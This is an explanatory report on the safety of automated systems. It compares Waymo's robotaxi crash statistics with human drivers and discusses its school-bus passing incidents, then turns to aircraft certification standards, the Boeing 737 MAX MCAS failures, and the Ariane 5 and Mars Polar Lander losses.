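According to Waymo's own figures through June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its human benchmark on all roads except freeways, and 82% fewer with any injury. The cars have still driven too few miles to say much about deaths alone. Waymo counts every crash in which something touched one of its moving cars, regardless of who was to blame.

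Waymo corrects the injury comparison for underreporting. A government study estimated that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not make the correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

A second correction is for location, because downtown streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs and robotaxis do much of their driving downtown. Waymo therefore weights the human rate towards the areas where its cars drive most. The two studies' human rates show how much this matters. In Phoenix, Teoh and colleagues found 1.33 injury crashes per million miles among human drivers. Dividing by 0.68 gives 1.96, close to Waymo's benchmark of 1.95. The rates also match closely in Los Angeles. In San Francisco, dividing 1.27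 by 0.68 gives 1.87, but Waymo's benchmark is 6.71.

Most of that gap probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used a region that includes Oakland and other places outside San Francisco. They also note that Californian crash records often lack coordinates and that some of the official mileage data changed suspiciously in 2024. Waymo's correction is right in principle, since cars that work downtown should be compared with people who drive downtown. But the 90% reduction it reports for San Francisco depends heavily on the size of the correction. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be lower than the uncorrected regional rate of 1.27, but by only 47%.

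Empty cars also complicate the injury figures, because a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a study of crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS), found that 28% of the driverless crashes in one comparison injured someone, against 66% of human crashes. Among occupied robotaxis, the share was 44%. By this estimate, empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. But they can't explain most of Waymo's advantage, because its cars also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and an airbag can deploy whether or not anyone is aboard.

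No comparable crash rates exist for Tesla's robotaxis or Zoox. IIHS explains that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. Without mileage, crash counts can mislead badly. Cruise had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes in the study period and Waymo had 64, but nobody outside Cruise can say whether its cars were safer. Waymo's record is good evidence about Waymo's cars, but an approver can't use it to vouch for another company's.

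### Different kinds of crash

Jang included the other companies by comparing types of crashes, which doesn't require mileage data. The study compared 828 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of crashes reported to the police. Jang used a language model to classify the companies' written accounts, and repeated the comparison under several definitions of a driverless car and a reportable crash.

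Two differences between driverless and human crashes held under every definition of driverless. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, as in a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, and so did single-vehicle crashes, such as running off the road into a tree. Under the main definition, the driverless share was 23% to 46% of the human share for turning crashes and 19% to 56% for single-vehicle crashes.

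The single-vehicle result is more reliable than the result for turns across another vehicle's path. When Jang checked the language model's labels against coded fields in the reports, the model had labeled too many crashes as single-vehicle and missed none, so the true share is probably even lower. The reports have no field showing whether a vehicle turned across another's path, and in one check Jang could not rule out coding errors as the cause of the difference in those crashes.

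In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, the driverless car struck another vehicle about once for every eight times it was struck. For human drivers the ratio is one to one, because every rear-end crash between two cars has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. Without Waymo, the ratio for driverless cars was one to seven, but the sample was so small that the true ratio could be nearly one to two. Jang calculated these ratios from coded data about where the vehicles touched. The language model's classifications tended to follow the crash accounts, which the companies write themselves. Of 26 crashes in which the contact points showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven.

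Waymo's later figures show a similar pattern in injury crashes.

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit cars driven by people, although the result just missed statistical significance. This suggests that Waymo's cars don't brake much more dangerously than people do, though surprising braking could still contribute to some crashes in which the other vehicle is recorded as the striking one. The simplest reading is that Waymo's cars avoid most of the crashes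 they could cause alone but can do less about those that other drivers cause.

Small samples can also suggest differences that aren't there. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, based on only three crashes. Waymo's later table lists nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 65 expected at the human rate.

### Errors that a person would rarely make

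Crash statistics leave out dangerous acts that hurt nobody. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the school district in Austin documented 19 cases in which Waymos illegally passed its buses, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

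Waymo said it had updated the software on every affected car by mid-November 2025, and it filed a formal recall in December. But its cars kept passing stopped school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one case, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

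Both the machine and the person failed here. Reason's best-known idea, set out in Reason (2000), in *Human error*, is that an accident usually needs weaknesses in several layers of defence to line up, like the holes in slices of Swiss cheese. Some of these weaknesses are "latent conditions", which designers and managers create long before anyone is in danger. The assistant's wrong answer was the immediate failure in Austin. A design that let one wrong answer release a car that had already stopped correctly looks like a latent condition. (A later section covers how well people supervise machines.)

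Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Five other vehicles, all ordinary passenger vehicles, passed the same bus that morning. A 2025 survey cited by School Bus Fleet estimated that there are about 39.3 million illegal passings a year in the United States. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, which works out to about one illegal passing for every 81,000 miles. The known Waymo cases can't be used to calculate a comparable rate because they include only those that a school or a camera caught.

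Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in a much stranger way than human drivers do. NHTSA says the defect could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then pass it. A person who has stopped for a bus would rarely set off again with the lights still flashing. A car that stops and then moves may be more dangerous to a child at the kerb than one that never slows, because the child may take the stop as a signal that it is safe to cross.

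In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the software fix had worked. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix, which shows that the hazard remained, as Koopman had already pointed out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. The fix may still have had some effect, because the later period contained more school days and Waymo's fleet was growing. Waymo responded that it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). The last incident that the NTSB is known to have added to its investigation took place on 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*).

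### Failing together

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, but the company later said that some had sent requests to remote staff to confirm this, and that the surge in requests had delayed the replies. Stationary cars at junctions added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service. A single car waiting a minute for a reply is a nuisance, but when many wait at once, each lengthens the delay for the others.

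Waymo's cars have also driven into floodwater. People do this too, but each driver judges the water separately and some turn back, whereas cars with the same software are likely to respond the same way.

In a hypothetical city of 1,000 cars, each car drives into floodwater on one day in 1,000 on average, so the city averages one such car a day. If the cars do so independently, the number on any particular day approximately follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one.

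Now suppose the cars never make this error on ordinary days, but share a defect that a rare kind of storm triggers on one day in 1,000. On that day, all 1,000 cars drive into the water, so the average is still one car a day.

| | Independent errors | One shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| Average cars in floodwater per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with none | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of none in the first year | Practically zero | 69% |
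| Most likely worst day in ten years | 6 cars | 1,000 cars |

Rescue crews can reach six cars in a day but not 1,000, so the harm per car would probably be much greater in the storm. The fleet with the shared defect would also look better for a long time. After a year, it would probably have a perfect record, while the other fleet would have had about 365 cars in the water. But a storm tests all the cars at once, so the year provides only 365 trials for this defect, one for each day. The rule of three would mislead an approver who counted the 365,000 car-days as independent trials.

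Most real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes, but even a small proportion of shared errors can make many cars fail on the same day. If a tenth of the errors came from the shared defect and the rest were independent, the average number of errors would stay the same, but the city would still have a day with 1,000 cars failing about once every 27 years.

Human errors are also partly correlated. Reason observed that they fall into recurrent patterns, because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. Twenty drivers can skid on the same icy bridge in one morning. But people vary in caution, experience and eyesight, and Reason describes this variability as one of the most important safeguards in organisations that handle dangerous technology well. A fleet of cars that all run the same version of the software has much less of this variability. The company can restore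 some of it by releasing an update to a few cars first, or by giving the cars safeguards that don't share the software's defects.

### Does a better average excuse unfamiliar errors?

The case for accepting unfamiliar errors is that people injured in ordinary crashes matter just as much as those injured in strange ones. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes than its cars over the same distance. Waymo's cars drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. If regulators had stopped the whole fleet for one of those months and people had driven those miles instead, there would have been about 50 more injury crashes by the same benchmark. News stories about robotaxis would not have covered the people hurt in those crashes. If a strange error does injure someone, the crash normally enters Waymo's statistics like any other, so on this view the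 average already includes it.

Waymo's published crash comparison with human drivers doesn't capture every harm its cars may cause. It reasonably leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police data on human drivers leave them out too. This would exclude the October 2025 crash near the Golden Gate Bridge, in which a driver steering around a stopped Waymo hit a pickup truck. That crash happened on a freeway, which the figures don't cover anyway, but the same thing can happen on a city street. Robotaxis that stop in odd places may cause more crashes of this kind than human drivers do, and the comparison would not show it. Crash figures also don't count the harm when stalled cars block a junction and delay a fire engine. And an average of past crashes can't include a failure shared by many cars that hasn't happened yet.

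Critics also point out that a human driver with a 20-year safe record still gets a fine for passing a stopped school bus. Teoh and colleagues, whose results favour Waymo, write that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a deployment "safe". Unfamiliar errors are also harder for others to guard against. Pedestrians learn to watch for a driver looking at a phone, but they have little experience of a car that stops correctly and then starts again for no visible reason.

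The critics are right that an average can't justify leaving a known hazard in place. A company that can stop its cars from passing school buses should do so, however few people its cars injure elsewhere. But the average is the best evidence on whether the cars should be on the road at all, and on city streets it strongly favours Waymo's cars. A regulator can act on both points by restricting the cars only where the fault matters. For instance, it could keep them off school bus routes at the start and end of the school day until Waymo has shown that the repair works. California did something similar when it barred the cars from freeways but let them continue on city streets.

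## How is aircraft automation certified, and where has certification failed?

California restricted Waymo's cars after their faults appeared on the road. Aircraft makers have to examine possible faults earlier, because an airliner can't carry passengers until an authority has certified that it meets set safety requirements. Automatic landing is a good example to follow through this process because it puts a machine in control of an airliner with several hundred people aboard, close to the ground, where pilots have very little time to correct a mistake.

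An airliner landing automatically follows two radio beams from the airport, one for the runway's centreline and one for the descent path. A radio altimeter measures its height. At roughly 50 feet the computers raise the nose to soften the touchdown, a manoeuvre called the flare, and then keep the aircraft straight on the runway. In thick fog the pilots may see the runway only seconds before the wheels touch it. According to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, jumbo jets could land this way in the early 1970s, using spare computers. The Boeing 747 had three computers, and the Lockheed TriStar had two self-checking pairs.

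### How often each failure may happen

Engineers first ask what would happen if automatic landing stopped working or worked incorrectly, and consider the causes later. They assign each outcome to one of five classes, which the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) lists with their limits. The examples in the last column are illustrative because the actual classification depends on the aircraft.

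| Class | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Example from automatic landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | The system stops recording past landings for the airline's statistics |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | The system is unavailable before the approach, so the crew diverts to a clear airport |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | The system disconnects with a warning at 1,000 feet, and the crew climbs away |
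| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | The system disconnects with a warning just above the runway in fog |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | The system steers off the runway at touchdown without a warning |

Regulators derived the limit for catastrophic failures from a rough calculation. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed, by their own admission arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion flight hours.

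Besides requiring a low calculated probability of catastrophic failure, the FAA requires designers to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and to show that the result would not be catastrophic. The rule exists because nobody can test one part for long enough to show that it fails only once in a billion hours, but a manufacturer can measure a failure rate of one in 10,000 hours and combine several such parts. The FAA makes exceptions only in rare cases, such as when a failure is so physically implausible that the agency accepts it will never happen.

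Suppose, with invented numbers, that three computers control the landing and outvote any one that disagrees. Each fails once in 10,000 hours, and the critical part of the approach lasts three minutes. Each computer then has a 5 in a million chance of failing in those three minutes, so the chance that two of the three fail is about 7.5 in 100 billion. If the average flight lasts two hours, that is less than 4 in 100 billion per flight hour, well within the limit.

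But this assumes that all three computers were working when the approach began. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having already failed unnoticed, which engineers call a latent failure, the risk rises to about 1.5 in a million per flight hour, or 1,500 times the limit. Most of that risk comes from the chance that two computers had failed before the approach began. The usual remedy is to have the system test itself before every approach and alert the pilots if a computer has failed.

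### From the hazard to the code

Two documents from the engineering association SAE International, both revised in December 2023, describe how to produce a design that meets these limits. ARP4761A covers safety assessment methods, and ARP4754B covers the development process that uses them.

For automatic landing, the process starts with the functional hazard assessment that produced the table above. In a preliminary safety assessment, engineers draw fault trees for a proposed design and divide the allowed probability of failure among its parts. This step produces requirements such as three computers, separate power supplies and a self-test. Engineers then use a common-cause analysis to check whether one event, such as a lightning strike or a burst pipe, could disable all three computers. Once the system is built, they repeat the calculation with the actual parts in a final assessment and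 check that tests support it.

This arithmetic doesn't cover mistakes in the software. If all three computers run the same program, a mistake in it can make them fail together, and the vote won't help. So the process also gives each function a development assurance level from A (the strictest) to E, the same scale EASA uses to limit learned components. Different parts can have different levels. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a common arrangement in which a simple monitor meets level A and the complicated function it watches meets only level C.

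DO-178C, the software standard, lists the objectives required at each level, such as showing that the code matches its requirements. For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work has to check it.

| Level | Objectives | Of which need an independent check | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Every statement, both outcomes of every decision, and the separate effect of every condition |
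| B | 69 | 18 | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | 26 | 2 | No coverage requirement |
| E | 0 | 0 | No coverage requirement |

The test for the separate effect of every condition is called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Suppose a program starts the flare if automatic landing is engaged and at least one of two altimeters reads below 50 feet. Four tests are enough:

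| Test | Engaged | Altimeter 1 below 50 feet | Altimeter 2 below 50 feet | Flare starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the system is engaged, so they show that this condition affects the result. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for the first altimeter, and tests 3 and 4 for the second. Test 1 alone would satisfy level C, and tests 1 and 2 would satisfy level B. If a programmer forgot to include the second altimeter, test 4 would catch the error, but the tests required for levels C and B would not.

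But the program could pass all four tests and still be dangerous, because the rule is bad. One faulty altimeter that reads zero would start the flare at any height. Something similar happened to a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam in February 2009. At almost 2,000 feet, its left radio altimeter began to show minus 8 feet. The automatic throttle reduced the engines to idle for touchdown, as its designers had specified for that reading. The crew noticed the falling speed too late, and nine people died.

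Nobody tests whether level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, because such a test is infeasible, as the earlier section on testing showed. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, so it relies instead on a disciplined development process, which is stricter where a failure would be worse. DO-178C states that meeting a level does not give the software a failure rate. A fault tree for automatic landing therefore contains measured failure rates for computers, sensors and power supplies, but normally no number for mistakes in the program.

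### Why airliners are reliable

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says that fly-by-wire controls had not caused a death in more than 25 years. This record suggests that some part of the certification system works, but it can't show how much of the safety is due to the calculations and the 71 objectives.

John Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, thinks the calculations get too much credit for aircraft safety, an argument he makes in his book *Rational Accidents* and more briefly in *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017). Tests and models could predict one failure in a billion hours only if they matched the real world in every respect that matters, and engineers cannot confirm that they do. For instance, regulators fire dead birds into running engines, and use freshly killed ones because thawed birds lose moisture. Experts still disagree about which birds to use, how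 many to fire and at what speed.

Downer gives three reasons for the good record. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so each new airliner is much like the last. Thousands of similar aircraft fly for decades and reveal rare faults. Investigators study each failure, and designers correct what they find. Airliners have rounded windows, for example, because two de Havilland Comets were lost in the 1950s, after pressure tests had failed to show how stress built up at the corners of the windows. Fly-by-wire controls and composite materials spent decades in military aircraft before civil manufacturers adopted them. A regulator who approves a new airliner is therefore mostly relying on the record of older ones.

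Downer's counter-example is Concorde, which differed from the standard design in its wings, materials, speed and altitude. It made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, in July 2000. One crash is a small sample, and by the Poisson method it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in about 10,000 flights to one in nearly a million. Downer cites an estimate that someone would have to take an airline flight every day for 19,000 years to have an even chance of dying in a crash, which is about one death in 10 million flights. Even at the lowest rate in its range, Concorde was about ten times as dangerous as that.

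The Concorde crash supports the argument less well than the rate does. A strip of metal on the runway burst a tyre, and the debris led to a ruptured fuel tank and a fire. The danger was already known from service, because burst tyres had damaged Concorde's tanks before, beginning in 1979, but the corrections that followed were too weak.

The idea of slow change is also hard to test. Downer treats composite airframes as a modest step, but notes that other researchers found many engineers who considered them radical. If every innovation that turns out well counts as modest, no evidence could contradict the argument. The argument also undervalues the calculations for hardware, where engineers have measured failure rates and the rule against single failures has forced them to add backup components. For software and unforeseen combinations of events, though, Downer seems right that experience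 has provided assurance that no calculation could.

This matters for machines with no such history. Downer writes that anyone trying to make a fundamentally different design as reliable "would have to start almost from the beginning". Penguin Random House's summary of Downer's book *Rational Accidents* says that aviation's practices transfer to other technologies much less than people believe. A company that follows aviation's standards for a humanoid robot would copy the part of the system that is easiest to write down, but the robot would still lack the history.

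A new machine may still mature faster than the airliner did. Most robotaxi crashes are minor, so a company can learn from hundreds of them without hundreds of deaths, and it can send a correction to the whole fleet overnight. At 25 miles an hour, Waymo's 271.3 million miles amount to about 11 million hours of driving, which is a lot for one company but only about 1% of a billion hours. The harder condition is a stable design. Retraining a neural network can unintentionally change its behaviour in some situations, so the lessons and test miles from one version may not apply to the next.

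### The Boeing 737 MAX

A familiar design can also make a new function look less new than it is. In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967. The MAX's larger engines, mounted in a different position, changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It acted when a sensor reported a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

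MCAS was originally designed to move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. AirInsight quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that the limit rose to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again after the pilots had corrected it, so several movements could add up.

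MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. The rule against catastrophic single failures applies only to failures that the manufacturer has classed as catastrophic. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing had classed unintended MCAS activation as major, so the rule did not prohibit this design. The limit for major failures would allow a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, to have 30 failures of one kind every year, while the limit for catastrophic failures would allow one in about 330 years.

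The milder class depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within a few seconds. AirlineRatings gives the figure as three seconds, while the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, gives it as four. In November 2012, before Boeing raised the limit on MCAS, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing recorded this in an internal document, which it updated six times between 2015 and 2018, but it never told the FAA and no rule required it to.

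Pilots would also have reacted faster if they had known that MCAS existed. Boeing wanted airlines to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 its employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older function, Speed Trim, because presenting it as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". On the morning of 30 March 2016, two senior managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing's chief technical pilot knew about the redesign when he made the request.

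Some of the people who should have caught the problems with MCAS worked for Boeing. The FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer, called authorized representatives, check compliance on its behalf, partly because it can't employ a specialist in every system of every aircraft. One of these representatives accepted the 2013 plan for describing MCAS. In December 2015 another asked by email whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. That fault later contributed to both crashes, but his concern did not reach the FAA or change the design.

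On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off in Indonesia with a newly installed, refurbished sensor. The sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. Afterwards, the captain reported several warnings but did not mention that the crew had used the cutout switches. The next day, a different crew flew the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

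An FAA analysis that December estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. The FAA had already ordered airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a software change. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed soon after take-off. The pilots did cut the power to the stabiliser, but they couldn't move it by hand at that speed and apparently switched the power back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

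Boeing shared the blame with others. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, the Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors, including the single sensor and the missing entries in the maintenance log. The investigators also criticised the airline's maintenance, its pilots and the sensor's supplier. But under the FAA's method, designers should allow for reasonably foreseeable errors by mechanics and crews. Repairing a sensor badly is such an error, and a comparison with the second sensor could have stopped MCAS from acting on the faulty reading.

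### What changed afterwards

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX for 20 months or more. In the version that the FAA cleared in November 2020, MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and can't push harder than the pilots can pull. Pilots now have to train for it in a simulator.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and it cannot delegate findings on a critical new feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond.

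The FAA's 2024 guidance, the source of the severity table, implements another part of that law. If a safety assessment depends on the crew acting, the manufacturer should verify that the warning appears, that pilots will recognise it and that they can respond in time. If they can't, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system. Boeing's ten-second result would have failed this check if the FAA had seen it.

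Safety assessments are still weak on crew error, whose probability nobody can yet calculate, according to the FAA. If specialists judge that pilots will notice a warning and can manage the response, the assessment may treat the response as successful. The calculation for the aircraft then includes hardware failure probabilities as small as one in a billion, but effectively sets the probability of human error to zero.

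The reforms also deal mainly with design. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because the bolts that should have held it were missing. Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, finds this failure more worrying because it was so ordinary. He argues that rules can require more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification but can't fully define the difference, so a lot depends on the manufacturer's judgement and priorities. Describing MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim was a judgement of that kind.

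### What other settings lack

Aviation's methods work in surroundings that aviation also controls. When an airliner lands automatically in fog, controllers keep other aircraft off the runway and vehicles away from the antennas, because a large metal object nearby can bend the radio beams that guide the plane. A robotaxi has to drive on streets that nobody has cleared for it. A warehouse is more like an airport, since the operator can mark out routes, train everyone on the floor and keep visitors out, but almost none of this is possible in a home.

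Airliners also have two trained pilots who practise emergencies in simulators, and certification relies heavily on them. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, point out that the current approach relies on automated functions handing control to a person when there is a safety concern. Even trained crews sometimes fail to take over successfully, as on Air France 447 in 2009 (see the section on human supervision). Certification of a machine with nobody on board can't rely on a crew, so many failures that count as minor or major in an airliner because the crew can deal with them would have to move up a severity class.

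The third condition is a system for learning from failure. Under Annex 13 of the international civil aviation convention, states investigate serious accidents to prevent others, not to assign blame. Stoop, in *Aviation safety and risk*, lists the annex's purposes as standard reporting, expert participation and the rapid spread of safety information. This is why investigators in Indonesia could publish a detailed account of an American company's design within a year of the crash.

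Most useful warnings come from flights that land safely. In the United States, pilots, controllers and mechanics can describe their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names before it shares a report, and someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. An LSE Blogs review of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls* attributes the safety of modern flying to decades of learning from errors in this way. The system still depends on what people write down, as the flight before the Lion Air crash showed.

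Robotaxi companies in the United States have to report crashes to NHTSA, but they do not have to report every dangerous act that ends without a crash. Much of the evidence about robotaxis passing school buses, for example, came from the schools. The remote assistant who gave the wrong answer in the Austin case probably knows why the question was hard. In aviation, a controller who had made a comparable mistake could have explained it to NASA in confidence. Robotaxi remote assistants and people who work beside warehouse robots appear to have no equivalent channel.

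## What has spaceflight learned about automation that cannot be fully tested on the ground?

Unlike an airliner, a spacecraft landing on Mars has no pilots to take over and may be the only one of its design. It also can't wait for help from Earth, because Mars is on average 225 million kilometres away, according to NASA, and a radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes to arrive. Mars Polar Lander, an American probe that reached the planet in December 1999, needed only about five and a half minutes to descend through the atmosphere to the ground, so controllers could not have learned that the descent had begun until it was over.

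Signal delay is negligible close to Earth, but events can still happen too fast for people to respond. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up just over two seconds after its guidance failed.

Engineers can't test a whole flight on the ground. A turntable can reproduce a rocket's rotation, but no test bench reproduces its acceleration in all three directions. No chamber on Earth can provide the eleven months of weightlessness on the way to Mars, during which propellant can creep from one tank to another. Engineers therefore test the pieces separately and use analysis and simulation to combine the results. This requires assumptions, and several spacecraft have failed because one of those assumptions was wrong.

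### What NASA requires before people fly

A spacecraft must meet NASA's human-rating requirements before it carries the agency's astronauts. These requirements start from the assumption that some parts will fail.

- No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and for some functions the craft must survive any two failures. Engineers call this one-fault or two-fault tolerance.
- The crew must be able to override the automation and steer by hand, except where switching to manual control would itself be catastrophic or, in some designs, during the climb through the atmosphere.
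- Functions that keep the crew alive must work without contact with Earth.
- The design must limit the harm that critical software can do if it behaves dangerously.

NASA also runs a centre in West Virginia for independent verification and validation, where engineers with their own budget and managers check the most critical software.

For private companies' flights to the International Space Station, NASA set a loss-of-crew target of no more than 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission. Aviation's limits apply instead to each hour and each kind of failure. By the rule of three, demonstrating NASA's target rate would take about 810 flights without a loss. The space shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years and lost two crews, or about one in 68 flights. Analysts therefore use component failure rates and models to calculate whether a spacecraft meets the target. Such calculations can be badly wrong. Before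 the Challenger accident in 1986, some NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

### Assumptions that failed in flight

Ariane 5 carried two identical inertial reference systems, which calculate a rocket's orientation and movement from its rotation and acceleration. Their software was almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to a software step that converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a smaller number format. The value had always fitted on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and the value became too large for the format about 30 seconds after lift-off.

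The developers had found seven variables that could cause this error but protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin, but nobody checked that reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory.

The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit followed 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, where it makes sense to switch off the faulty computer and let its twin take over. Here the fault was in the design, so the rule switched off two healthy computers. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the rocket swung its nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The software responsible wasn't needed after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets it allowed a quick restart after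 a late hold in the countdown, which had happened once, in 1989.

Engineers could have found this on the ground by feeding simulated signals for the planned trajectory into a real unit, even though they couldn't reproduce the acceleration. But the project's partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification. In 1992 they also decided to use a simulation of the unit in tests of the complete flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

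Mars Polar Lander probably failed because of a false touchdown signal. Its engines were meant to stop when a magnetic sensor in any of its three legs detected the ground. *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* (Casani, 2000) describes the most likely sequence of events. The legs unfolded while the lander still hung from its parachute, and the movement briefly triggered at least one sensor. The software stored any signal that lasted for two consecutive readings. At a height of 40 metres, it began to act on touchdown signals, and the stored one shut down the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of 2.4.

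False signals from the sensors in Mars Polar Lander's legs may have caused its loss, but nobody can confirm this because the project had saved money by sending no data during the descent. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) calls the evidence for this cause compelling but does not rule out others. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000) found that no software requirement called for clearing false signals. A leg deployment test might have exposed the problem, but a design error had left the sensors miswired, and engineers did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring.

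A few weeks before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior engineers had already included a premature touchdown signal in a fault tree. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, satisfied them by describing how it had designed and tested the software. In safety-case terms, the reviewers had the right sub-claim but accepted a description of the software as evidence for it. The JPL Special Review Board urged the laboratory to return to the principle of "test as you fly, and fly as you test".

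Two other spacecraft failed because of how their software handled measurements that conflicted with its calculations. A spacecraft keeps a running estimate of its position and velocity and corrects it with measurements. If a measurement differs widely from the estimate, the software needs a rule for which to keep.

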